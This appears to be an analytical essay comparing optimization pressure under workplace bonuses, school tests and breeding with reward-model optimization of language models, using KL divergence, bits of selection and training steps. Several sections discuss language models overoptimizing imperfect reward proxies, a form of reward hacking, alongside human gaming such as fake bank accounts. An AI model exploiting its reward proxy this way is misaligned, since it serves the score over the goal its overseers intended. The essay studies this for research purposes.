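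A KL cost also rises when an employee does worse than her baseline. In the table of bonuses, an employee who let her average fall by half a standard deviation would bear the same $12.50 cost as one who raised it by that much. Krähmer assumes instead that higher returns always cost more to produce, which rules out divergences. Hebert's choice is easier to defend if the baseline is what the employee prefers to do without extra pay, since she would then dislike any departure from it. It would be wrong for an employee whose baseline depends on a supervisor watching her.

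### From scores back to nats

If the price per nat is unreliable, one can skip the money and estimate K from its effect on scores. The employee's problem supplies the necessary inequality. Write t for b/c and measure scores from their baseline average. Tilting is her best choice at any t, and it gives her an objective of c ln Z, so no other distribution q can give her more:

t × (average score under q) − K ≤ ln Z, where Z is the baseline average of e^(ts).

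A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln Z is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The shift in the average score is then at most K/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, and t = √(2K)/σ makes it tightest:

shift in average score ≤ σ√(2K).

This is the ceiling that Mroueh applied to language models. Turned round, it gives a floor under K:

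K ≥ ½ (shift/σ)².

Many organizations have the data to calculate the floor, which requires only the average before, the average after and a value for σ. In the typing experiment, the best-paid group scored 0.90 standard deviations above the unpaid group. If unpaid scores had tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bonus moved behaviour by at least 0.41 nats, which is about the KL divergence of best-of-3 sampling. A reform that raised exam results by a tenth of a standard deviation would have a floor of 0.005 nats.

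The floor depends heavily on the condition on the tails. Any score confined to a fixed range is sub-Gaussian if σ is set to half the range. DellaVigna and Pope excluded everyone above 4,000 points, so σ = 2,000 is valid whatever the shape of the distribution, but using it lowers the floor from 0.41 to 0.05 nats. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails means there may be no floor for uncapped sales or investment returns.

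A lower bound also cannot show that pressure was low, because staff might rearrange their whole working day in response to a new target without changing their average score.

### KL between scores

An organization that keeps every score, and not just the average, can calculate the KL divergence between the score distributions before and after. This can never exceed the KL divergence between the behaviours themselves. With Q(s) as the share of scores equal to s after the change,

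K of behaviours = K of scores + Σ Q(s) × K(s),

where K(s) compares the mix of behaviours that earn the score s before and after. Those terms cannot be negative. They are all zero if the mix at each score stays the same and only the frequency of each score changes.

Best-of-n works this way when no two answers tie, because it chooses only by score. Tilting does too. For both, the K of the scores equals the K of the complete answers. For reinforcement learning, the sum would include changes that the reward model ignores, such as greetings at the start of an answer, but the K of the scores would not.

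This makes the K of the scores a candidate for a common measure for organizations and trained models. That is an inference from the equation above, and none of the works discussed here proposes it. Mattsson and Weibull come close to the underlying idea when they require that an employee's effort cost stay the same when outcomes with equal pay are merged.

The measure needs no price per nat. It also needs no zero point or unit for the score, because relabelling every score leaves the shares unchanged. Suppose a firm divides last year's sales figures into four bands, each containing 25% of them, and after a new bonus the same bands contain 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the figures. The K of the scores is 0.11 nats, slightly less than the $50 bonus produced in the invented example. A researcher could make the same calculation with reward-model scores before and after training.

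However, both sides must use the same number of bands. For best-of-4, ten equal bands capture 0.63 of the 0.64 nats. For best-of-1,000, they capture only 2.3 of the 5.9, because the divergence measured with ten equal bands can't exceed ln 10. Small samples inflate the estimate instead. Even if nothing had changed and the baseline were known precisely, 100 new scores sorted into ten bands would show about 0.045 nats on average by chance. A trainer can make this error negligible by generating more answers, but a firm can't do the same with only 100 salespeople.

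Luck also lowers K in organizations. If half the variance in normally distributed sales figures comes from the economy or the weather, the K of the figures is half what it would be if they reflected only the salesperson's work. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so its scores contain no such noise. Equal K values would therefore suggest that the salespeople had changed more than the model.

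A more basic limitation is that the K of the scores measures only changes in the proxy. If every employee at a bank replaced ten genuine accounts with ten fake ones, K would be zero because each employee's account total would stay the same.

### Per answer, per worker or per firm

KL divergence adds up over independent decisions. If a bonus moves one worker by 0.125 nats, it moves 1,000 independent workers by a total of 125 nats, although each worker is under no more pressure than the first. That total is far above the 10 nats at which OpenAI's models typically began to get worse, but the 10 nats is for a single answer, and 1,000 such answers would total 10,000 nats.

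KL divergence also adds up over time. A worker whose daily figures shift by half a standard deviation moves 0.125 nats each day and, if the days are independent, 31 nats over 250 working days. The larger number reflects accumulated evidence of the change. The shift is hard to notice in one day's figures, but over the year it adds up to almost 8 standard deviations of the annual total.

The firm's K differs from the sum of the workers' K values if their decisions are linked. Suppose head office writes one sales script and all 1,000 workers follow it word for word, both before and after the bonus. Changing the script is then a single decision, so the firm's K equals one worker's K. If the workers instead acted independently before the bonus and coordinated after it, the firm's K would be larger than the sum.

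The same displacement gives a far smaller KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word) than per answer, so any comparison must first fix the unit. A sensible unit might be the item that receives a score. For a language model, this is usually a complete answer. For a salesperson on a quarterly bonus, it is the quarter's sales, and at Wells Fargo, where the target was a number of products per customer, it could be one customer.

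That rule is still a convention. If a firm switched from annual to monthly bonuses and its staff worked as before, the K per scored item would fall to a twelfth. Researchers could report both K per item and the number of items per year, which would at least let readers convert between figures.

The floor on K depends on the square of the gain in standard deviations, so the choice of standard deviation affects K even more than it affects the size of the gain. If one typist's own scores varied half as much as those of the whole group, using her standard deviation instead of the group's would raise the floor from 0.41 to 1.6 nats. The 10-nat figure for language models comes from comparing answers to the same prompt, so the closest counterpart is comparing each worker with her own past scores.

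### Tricks that nobody used before

The formula for K divides by each behaviour's baseline share. If that share is zero and the behaviour appears after the bonus, K is infinite, however rare the behaviour is. In the contract model, a behaviour with a baseline share of zero also has a tilted share of zero, because zero multiplied by e^(bs/c) is zero for every bonus. So in this model, no bonus can lead people to invent a new trick.

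Best-of-n has the same restriction, since it can only select answers that the baseline model produces. In reinforcement learning, K is normally finite and the trainer can calculate it, because a language model gives every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. An organization has only its records, and a trick missing from them may have been impossible, unthought of or just rare.

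Suppose a bank finds no fakes among 10,000 independent accounts opened before a bonus was introduced, and 5% of accounts opened afterwards are fake. A baseline rate above about 3 in 10,000 is then unlikely. At that rate, K is 0.21 nats. If the true rate was one in a million, K is 0.49 nats, and each further tenfold reduction adds 0.12. The bank can therefore report that K is at least 0.21 nats, but it can't give an upper limit.

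Targets can cause a similar problem even without a new trick. With the costs that Krähmer studies, the entrepreneur produces only a few distinct returns out of a continuous range, so K is infinite relative to a baseline spread smoothly over that range. In practice, sales figures come in whole units, so K would be finite but would depend heavily on the size of the unit. If everybody at a firm lands exactly on quota, rounding sales to the nearest dollar instead of the nearest $1,000 could add up to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to K.

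## Can ranks and selection ratios serve as the common unit?

A rank needs no price per nat and no unit of score. If a salesperson's quarter beats 15 of every 16 quarters from before a bonus, and a model's answer outscores 15 of every 16 answers from before training, each result is in the top sixteenth of its own baseline distribution. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, expressed this idea in bits:

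bits = −log₂(share of baseline outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

An outcome has 4 bits of optimization if one-sixteenth of possible outcomes are at least as good, and about 20 bits if only one in a million is. Each further bit halves that share. "At least as good" refers to the preferences of whoever is optimizing, so for a bonus or a reward model it means scoring at least as high on the proxy.

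The share depends only on the order of the outcomes, so a monotone rescaling of the proxy leaves it unchanged. An analyst can count sales in dollars or in log dollars, or add 10 to every reward score, and get the same number of bits. Reward scores have no natural zero, which made their elasticities arbitrary, but this measure doesn't need one. The logarithm in the formula is still a choice, because the plain share would put outcomes in the same order with different spacing. With the logarithm, the bits for independent achievements add up. Reaching the top sixteenth on one task is 4 bits, and reaching it on each of two unrelated tasks, which happens once in 256 attempts, is 8 bits.

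However, outcomes average more than zero bits even without optimization pressure. A median outcome has 1 bit, and baseline outcomes average 1.44 bits if there are no ties. Among 1,000 workers under no pressure, the best will have about 10 bits. One impressive result is therefore poor evidence of pressure, and a fair comparison has to use averages.

### Answers, applicants and analyses

If no scores tie, the best of n independent draws has the same distribution of ranks whatever is being drawn. An engineer who keeps the best of 16 answers, an employer who hires the best-scoring of 16 applicants and a researcher who reports the most favourable of 16 analyses have therefore all selected equally hard. The winner's rank averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 bits. If scores are normally distributed, the winner's average score is a number of standard deviations above the baseline mean that depends only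 on n.

| n | Average bits | Average score, best of n (standard deviations) | Average score, top 1/n of a large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| 64 | 6.8 | 2.34 | 2.51 |

For the researcher, the standard deviation is the standard error of an estimate. If the true effect is zero, the best of 16 independent analyses will average 1.77 standard errors above zero. The p-value, which scientists already report, is a share of this kind. It is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. The usual cut-off of 0.05 equals 4.3 bits, and the best of 16 independent analyses would pass it 56% of the time. Real analyses of one data set overlap, so choosing the best of 16 is weaker selection than choosing the best of 16 fresh samples from a language model.

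### Selection intensity in breeding

Animal and plant breeders routinely use a scale like the last column of the table. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the selected animals or plants exceed the average candidate. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives it for normally distributed scores as

k = z/p,

where p is the share that the breeder keeps and z is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. *Prediction of Genetic Resistance for Scrapie in Ungenotyped Sheep*, for example, uses an intensity of 0.798 for keeping every animal above the mean. Best-of-2 also keeps half the candidates, but it is less strict and reaches only 0.56.

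Breeders then predict the improvement in true merit. The formula in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* is

R = kσρ,

where σ is the standard deviation of true merit and ρ is its correlation with the score used for selection. Suppose an employer's interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with answer quality. Picking one of 16 raises true performance by 0.88 standard deviations for the employer and true quality by 1.41 for the engineer. The pressure is the same, and the difference in outcome comes entirely from the quality of the proxy, which has its own symbol.

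Selection intensity, k, is the closest thing to a working common scale, since the same k can describe selection for wool in sheep and for grain in wheat without converting units. Breeders also separate the selection they apply from its effect. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* distinguishes the intensity a breeder sets from the realized intensity, which is lower because a plant's visible traits only partly reflect its genes.

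The formula has two weaknesses as a general measure of pressure. First, R keeps rising with k, so the formula cannot describe overoptimization. Second, when selection repeats, multiplying the selection ratios does not give the result's rank in the original population. Suppose a breeder keeps the top half in each of four generations, with perfectly accurate scores, full inheritance and the same variation in each new generation. The ratios multiply to one in 16, or 4 bits. But the average rises by 4 × 0.80 = 3.2 standard deviations, a level that only about one in 1,400 of the original population exceeded, which is equivalent to 10.5 bits. Keeping the top sixteenth once would have raised the average by 1.97 standard deviations.

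The calculation also assumes that scores stay normally distributed. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that selection itself breaks this assumption after the first round, though the error may be small for traits that depend on very many genes. Even then, one round of selection differs from several, much as best-of-n differs from reinforcement learning, where each step starts from an already altered model. By contrast, a firm that keeps the better half of its existing staff four times, using the same scores, ends up with exactly the top sixteenth, as it would in a single cut.

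### What happens as the threshold rises

Several theories of Goodhart's law treat pressure as a rising cut-off on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the true goal plus an error, keep only the options in the top fraction α by proxy score, and plot the average true goal against log₂(1/α). The quantity log₂(1/α) is both Yudkowsky's measure for the worst option that survives and the KL divergence in bits, so ranks and KL divergence agree exactly for this kind of selection.

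The outcome along this axis depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. When the error is independent of the true goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the following.

| True goal | Error | Average true goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its unselected average |

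The last row resembles catastrophic Goodhart, with extreme errors dominating the highest proxy scores. Among the options that pass the threshold, the correlation between the true goal and the proxy even turns negative before the true goal has fully returned to its average. An option with a low true goal needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the option overshoots the threshold on average.

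The number of bits at which this starts varies widely. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true goal's, so the proxy is almost perfect to begin with. The problem starts at around 8 bits if the true goal has an upper limit, and at around 22 if the true goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than the error's. Two organizations with equally accurate proxies and equal pressure in bits could therefore be on opposite sides of the peak.

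El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest selecting no smaller a fraction of candidates than α = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too cautious as general advice to employers, and makes sense only when errors are heavy-tailed. If performance and errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9, hiring from the top 1% raises performance by 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for the top 49%.

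Kwa and colleagues prove that their contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also holds for thresholds, if the tails meet slightly stronger conditions and the error is independent of the true goal. They note that a threshold could represent an agent who picks at random among acceptable actions, which fairly describes an employee who does whatever meets the quota. A threshold also rules out the case in which a model exploits its proxy with almost no KL divergence, because a stricter threshold always means a larger K.

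Whether the error is independent of the true goal matters as much as the tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the two are dependent but jointly normal, and the true goal varies more, the true goal still rises in proportion to the threshold, although its correlation with the proxy among cases above the threshold shrinks to zero. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the true goal. In that example, the true goal falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect if the two were independent.

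In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the threshold model to general-purpose AI. They represent stronger training as conditioning on a smaller top share of the models that training could produce. They argue that the outcome depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails. They also argue that nobody can know the error's tail, because nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, and so the breaking point cannot be located in advance. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, for instance by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

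The middle of this argument is stronger than its beginning and end. A count of bits does not predict where performance on the true goal peaks unless one knows the tails and how errors relate to quality. But α here is a share of possible trained models, not of answers, and no developer can measure it, so the limit could not be set in these bits. Maier and colleagues also call harmful overoptimization a plausible default for such systems, though they acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Gao and colleagues predicted peak gold scores from reward model size, but they had a gold model to measure against.

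### Outcomes beyond the baseline's best

Hiring and best-of-n choose among existing options, whereas a bonus changes what people do. Ranks can describe both as long as the results stay within the baseline's range. In DellaVigna and Pope's typing experiment, the best-paid group scored 0.90 standard deviations above the unpaid group. If scores were normally distributed, an employer could have got a similar average without paying for points by picking the best of every three or four unpaid typists (0.85 and 1.03 standard deviations above the unpaid average). The bonus can therefore be expressed as a selection ratio. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of selection, because a top score is partly luck and the chosen typists would probably do worse next time.

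The conversion from ranks to bits fails once results fall outside the baseline's range. Suppose that none of a bank's 1,000 employees opened more than 300 accounts in the year before a bonus was introduced (invented figures). An employee who opens 301 the next year and one who opens 3,000 get the same rank, above everyone in the baseline. The formula gives both infinitely many bits, but a baseline of 1,000 employees can support only a claim of roughly 10 bits or more.

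KL divergence has a similar problem with behaviours absent from the baseline, but ranks depend only on the score. An employee who invents a new way to fake accounts and uses it to reach an ordinary total gets an ordinary rank.

More baseline data extends the range slowly, because observing an outcome at the 20-bit level takes about a million baseline samples. Collecting that many is feasible for a language model's answers but not for a firm's annual sales. A researcher could instead fit a curve to the tail and extrapolate, but the threshold theories show that the shape of the far tail, where she has no data, decides whether more pressure helps or harms. Ranks therefore work best for admissions, hiring, choice of analyses and best-of-n, and worst for strong bonuses and long reinforcement learning runs, which can produce results that the baseline never did.

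### Objections to using ranks alone

Critics of Yudkowsky's measure object that it depends on the baseline. An employer who hires one of 16 applicants has selected at 4 bits relative to the applicants. If only the top quarter of the profession applied, the same hire represents 6 bits relative to the profession. The choice of baseline matters even more for language models. Yudkowsky remarks that matching Shakespeare by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries, so even the ordinary answers of a model that wasn't trained for reward have an enormous number of bits relative to random text. Relative to the model's own earlier answers, they have 1.44 bits on average.

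KL divergence also depends on the baseline. The remedy is to state the baseline and, where possible, measure it with an experiment. DellaVigna and Pope's randomly assigned unpaid group shows what people do without the incentive. Most firms have only last year's figures, which already reflect other pressures.

Ties cause a different problem. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* describes a trait with two values, in which 10% of pigs have damage. The other 90% tie for best, so a breeder who selects on this trait alone gains nothing by keeping fewer than 90%. Each undamaged pig has 0.15 bits whether the breeder keeps 90% of the herd or 5%. The average improvement is 0.33 standard deviations in both cases, while the normal formula gives 2.06 for the top 5%. Pig breeders therefore calculate the intensity that selection actually achieved instead of reading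 it off a table. Similarly, in an organization, a pass-or-fail inspection can register very little pressure, however severe the penalty for failing.

Ranks also don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters for averaging. Moving one worker from the median to the top one in 1,024 adds 9 bits, and so does moving nine workers from the median to the top quarter. If scores are normally distributed, the single worker gains 3.1 standard deviations and the nine gain 6.1 in total. Ranks alone don't determine which change is larger, and averaging bits treats the two as equal only by assuming that every halving of the top share counts equally.

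One proposed repair weights each baseline outcome by its value above the worst possible outcome, then calculates the fraction of the total weight that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But the result changes if the list of possible outcomes is extended to include a terrible one that never happens. As that added outcome gets worse, the weights of the real outcomes become nearly equal, and the measure approaches Yudkowsky's.

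A better reply is that a measure of pressure need not also measure benefit. The breeders' formula separates the strength of selection from the value of the result, and so does a plot of the true goal against bits. This works for a single selection rule, but it helps less with a bonus that changes some employees' behavior a lot and others' hardly at all.

Yudkowsky's bits measure displacement, so they also leave out effort. Someone who finds an answer by trying 16 at random reaches the same rank as someone who writes an equally good one on the first attempt. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power, which shows in the results, from effort, which depends on how the searcher works, and calls effort "optimization pressure". When another reader raised the difference between climbing one hill and finding the highest of many, Yudkowsky replied that this was about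 how much effort something takes, which he was not trying to measure.

### A precedent in school testing

Education researchers have tried to build a common scale from ranks. In 1997 the US Congress asked for a study of whether a single scale could link commercial and state tests to one another and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes the standard method, equipercentile linking. If 75% of a group of pupils score 122 or less on test A, and 75% of the same group score 257 or less on test B, then 122 on A corresponds to 257 on B. Both scores mark off the top quarter of the group, which is 2 bits of selection.

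This method produces a conversion table for any two tests, including a reading test and a mathematics test, where the table would be meaningless. The National Research Council reached four conclusions:

- A single scale for the full array of existing tests is not feasible.
- Reporting individual scores from all those tests on the national assessment's scale is not feasible either.
- Linking two particular tests may be possible under limited conditions. Whether the results mean anything depends on the tests' content, format, margins of error, uses and consequences.
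- Links between most existing tests and the national assessment, for reporting individual scores, will be problematic. Unless a test closely resembles the assessment in content, format and uses, the link is likely to be unstable and potentially misleading.

One way to check a table is to build it separately for different groups of pupils and compare the results. Linn and Kiplinger's *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* compared eighth-grade mathematics results from four states in 1990 and 1992. In the two states that recorded pupils' sex, the tables for boys and girls were similar at low scores but diverged at high ones. According to CRESST (1994), a research centre on testing, Linn and Kiplinger judged such links good enough only for rough approximations. Divergence at high scores is a particular problem for a scale of optimization pressure, because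 strong pressure pushes results towards the top.

Even question format can change ranks. An interim report on test linking from the National Academies Press cites an analysis of the 1991 national mathematics assessment, in which scoring the multiple-choice and short-answer questions separately changed the order of the states.

Pressure can also make a table go out of date. The National Research Council warns that teaching to a high-stakes test threatens the stability of any link between that test and a low-stakes one. Low stakes distort scores too. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) notes that unmotivated pupils may not try hard, so their scores understate what they know. If a firm matched percentiles on two sales measures this year and then attached a bonus to one of them, the match could be wrong next year.

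Organizations and trained models are also hard to link because equipercentile linking requires one group that takes both tests, or equivalent groups, and no group contains both bank clerks and language-model answers. Matching the distributions of different groups on different tests is what the National Research Council calls moderation, the weakest form of linking, which supports only very general comparisons. Pairing a 4-bit sales year with a 4-bit model answer would be moderation. Hiring one of 16 applicants can be matched to keeping one of 16 answers without a linking table, because the number of candidates fixes the strength of selection in both cases. Bonuses and reinforcement learning runs can't be matched this way because they have no comparable number of candidates.

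## How many training steps is a year under a target?

Bonuses and reinforcement learning runs have no number of candidates to compare, but both have a duration, measured in years under a target for an employee and in training steps for a model. These figures are easy to collect, but they measure how long the pressure has lasted, not how far behaviour has moved. Years can't be converted into steps because neither has even a roughly fixed effect in its own domain.

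### What one training step does

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, K grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

An idealized calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(ηs), where s is the answer's score and η is the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each step. After t steps the factor is e^(tηs), which is tilting again. If baseline scores are normal with standard deviation σ,

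K = ½ (tησ)².

With ησ = 0.01, K reaches 0.5 nats after 100 steps, 2 after 200 and 10 after about 450. K grows with the square of t because every step pushes in the same direction. If the steps pushed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and K would grow only in proportion to t.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to √K. Its explanation is that a small change in behaviour shifts the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts K in proportion to the square of that size. Together, the two findings suggest that the proxy score should rise by a similar amount with each step, at least while the model is close to its baseline.

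That amount depends on the settings. In the formula, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. The spread of the scores matters just as much, because a reward model that gives nearly every answer the same score provides little direction for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, when training steps are infinitely small, a model's parameters stay close to their initial values if scores vary little under the starting model. The training algorithm can offset some of this. Gao and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of its updates, so multiplying every reward by ten would probably have changed little.

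Batch size, the number of examples behind each step, also matters, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. OpenAI measured how long training took to reach a set level, such as 1,000 points in the Atari game Beam Rider, with different batch sizes. Doubling the batch size halved the training time when batches were small, but made no difference when they were already very large. In a simple formula with this shape, the number of steps is proportional to 1 + N/B, where B is the batch size and N measures how noisy the examples are.

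| Batch size (N = 1,000) | Steps to the same score | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 1,100,000 |

Counting examples instead of steps doesn't fix the problem. In these illustrative figures, the three runs reach the same score even though their step counts and their example counts each vary tenfold.

With identical settings, Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model had a lower K than their 1.2-billion-parameter model after the same number of steps. Their training algorithm also discourages each update from moving the model far from a recent version, which makes K grow much more slowly. With a heavy enough KL penalty, K stopped growing, so the later steps of those runs added exposure but no displacement.

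### What one year does

Schools have the best records of how results change the longer a target is in place. According to Hoff (2000), researchers had found that scores on a new test regularly start low in the first year, rise fast for about two years, level off and then slowly decline. Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at the RAND Corporation, called the pattern "pretty much universal".

Education Week's *Education Report Roundup* (2009) describes a later analysis by the Center on Education Policy of 55 score trends in 16 US states, each covering at least six years of an unchanged test. Only 15 trends reached a plateau, while 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upwards.

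*An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), by the exam regulator Ofqual, estimates the size of the effect in England's GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18. Ofqual tracked the marks needed for each grade in over 1,500 exam units after a reform, reasoning that examiners raise these marks when pupils perform better. It estimated that the change in performance was worth about 2% a year in exam results for the first three years and 0.5% a year after that. A year just after a reform therefore had about four times the effect of a later one. The pace differed between exams, and some showed no gains.

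### Counting scored rounds instead

Scored rounds measure an organization's time under a target better than years do. In each round, people act, receive a score and have a chance to change what they do. An annual exam provides one round a year, a quarterly bonus four, and a call centre with daily figures about 250.

The count has to restart when the measure changes, as a US study shows. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that changed its high-stakes test after 1986. Scores are in grade equivalents, and the national average for pupils of that age was 3.7.

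| Mathematics, typical school | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | |
| 1987 | | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 (given by the researchers) | 4.3 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests in 1987, although a count of years under high-stakes testing would have continued without a break. Scores then recovered, mostly between the first and second rounds of the new test. Part of the initial fall came from the new test's more recent and harder national norms. Norms cannot explain the fall on the old test between 1986 and 1990, because the researchers scored it exactly as the district had. Low effort on a test without consequences does not seem to be the reason either, because pupils who took a second version of the new test for the researchers did about as well as they had on the official one.

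Rounds do not have a fixed effect either. Reading scores fell by eight months when the test changed and regained only one month over the same four rounds, which ended in 1990. The evidence also comes from only one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the district and its tests are unidentified, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to get access.

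Three other things affect how much a round can teach an organization:

- **Feedback per round.** A school that learns only whether it passed has little to work with. One that receives every pupil's answer to every question can see which topics cost it marks.
- **Staff turnover.** If a fifth of staff leave each year and newcomers have never worked under the target, average experience of it settles at about five years, even if the target is 20 years old.
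- **Spread between units.** Suppose each school has a 2% chance per round of discovering a particular trick. A school on its own would need 50 rounds on average, but among 100 schools that share what they find, there is an 87% chance that somebody discovers it in the first round.

What a language model learns stays in its parameters until further training changes them, so it has no equivalent of staff turnover. Every answer in a batch contributes to the same update, so there is also no delay in sharing lessons. A training step is therefore closer to a round in which all staff share what they learned and nobody leaves.

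### Pressure is different from information

Pressure on a school and information about what earns marks usually grow together, but the first year of a new exam separates them. Newton, in *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, describes how the quality of pupils' exam work in England can dip after a reform because teachers don't know the new specification well and have few past papers to practise with. Exam boards expect this and lower the grade boundaries so that results don't fall as well. The school may face the same stakes as the year before, but its teachers know less about what earns marks.

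As teachers learn more about an exam, they can use the information in different ways. Newton distinguishes coaching pupils in tricks for familiar questions from moving teaching time towards the parts of a subject that the exam tends to sample. Both can raise scores even if the stakes stay the same. Past papers for an exam with no consequences give teachers the means to do these things but little reason to. Measuring pressure by time mixes the effects of information and stakes, because each extra year under a target adds information even if the bonus never changes.

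In training, the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty corresponds to the stakes, and the scored answers provide the information, but only about the proxy. Information about the true goal enters earlier, through the comparisons used to build the reward model.

For this second kind, the number of different comparisons matters, and repeating them adds little. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

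### How far can a given amount of preference data take a model?

Aouad and colleagues put information about the true goal and displacement into one formula. Their theory imagines a large collection of possible answers whose true quality varies normally, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of them suitable. A trainer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the model by at most K nats from a baseline that ignores quality. The gain in true quality is then at most

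σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The K part is the ceiling already derived for the gain from a given KL divergence. The M part follows from the number of answers compared, which is at most 2M. About 2pM of these suit the prompt, and the trainer knows nothing about answers outside the comparisons. So she can do no better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons whose gain comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. Apart from constants, the achievable gain scales as √min(log M, K).

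They advise trainers to let K grow in line with ln(pM). This is hard to turn into a number because nobody has measured p, which is how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if every answer suits every prompt and 8.7 nats if one in a hundred does.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy.

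A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It still explained about 95% or 96% when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the returns to more data diminish quickly.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these percentages suggest. Each fit has only ten points, and a line in log M fit the smallest proxy about as well (99.0% against 99.2% without noise, and slightly better with noise). The data rule out gains proportional to M or √M. The researchers also increased M only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the benefit could come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. They did not train a model with reinforcement learning or use human labels, and list both as future work.

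The theory also explains why gains stop, but it explains less well why they reverse. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of quality from the available comparisons, so optimizing harder against it stops helping but does no harm. The falling gold scores come from reward models that make worse mistakes than this proxy does.

An organization could also have an M. Suppose a health regulator asks doctors to judge which of two patients received better care, and fits a hospital quality score to their answers. M would be the number of pairs judged, and the formula would suggest that the more pairs doctors judge, the further hospitals can safely pursue the score.

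M cannot represent years under a target, scored rounds or past papers, because these all teach people about the proxy. It is also undefined for a simple measure such as waiting times, which nobody fitted to comparisons. The ceiling would not hold for hospital staff, because the proof assumes that all knowledge of quality comes from the M comparisons, and a nurse can often see whether a patient is getting better.

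### Two numbers for exposure

A description of exposure therefore needs at least two numbers, the feedback received and the displacement reached. Two schools whose scores have risen equally may differ greatly if one has had one round of feedback and the other ten, since the first is probably still learning how the test works. Neither number includes the strength of the incentive, which has to be stated separately.

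We can compare a hypothetical hospital that has received a quarterly score for five years with a hypothetical training run of 500 steps, each with 256 answers. We assume that both sets of scores are normally distributed and that only their averages have moved, so the KL divergence between the scores before and after is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations.

| | Hospital | Training run |
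|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years | 500 steps |
| Scores received | 20 | 128,000 |
| Shift in average score (baseline standard deviations) | 2 | 4 |
| K of the scores (nats) | 2 | 8 |

If the model's average score rose by the same amount at every step, its shift matched the hospital's at step 250. The hospital's five years therefore equal 250 steps when measured by displacement, but less than a tenth of one step when measured by the number of scores received.

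Dividing 250 by five to get 50 steps a year would also be misleading. If the hospital made three-quarters of its improvement in the first year, as staff learned how the score worked, that year would equal about 188 steps and each later year an average of about 16. In the idealized formula, doubling the learning rate would halve all these step counts, even if nothing changed at the hospital.

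## Which comparisons of curve shape survive without a common scale?

Nobody can convert years under a target into training steps, but a school and a language model could still show the same pattern under pressure, where results improve quickly, level off and then get worse. Gao and colleagues fitted a quadratic formula to best-of-n and a logarithmic one to reinforcement learning. The question of which formula a bonus scheme resembles may have no answer, because stretching parts of the horizontal axis can turn one into the other.

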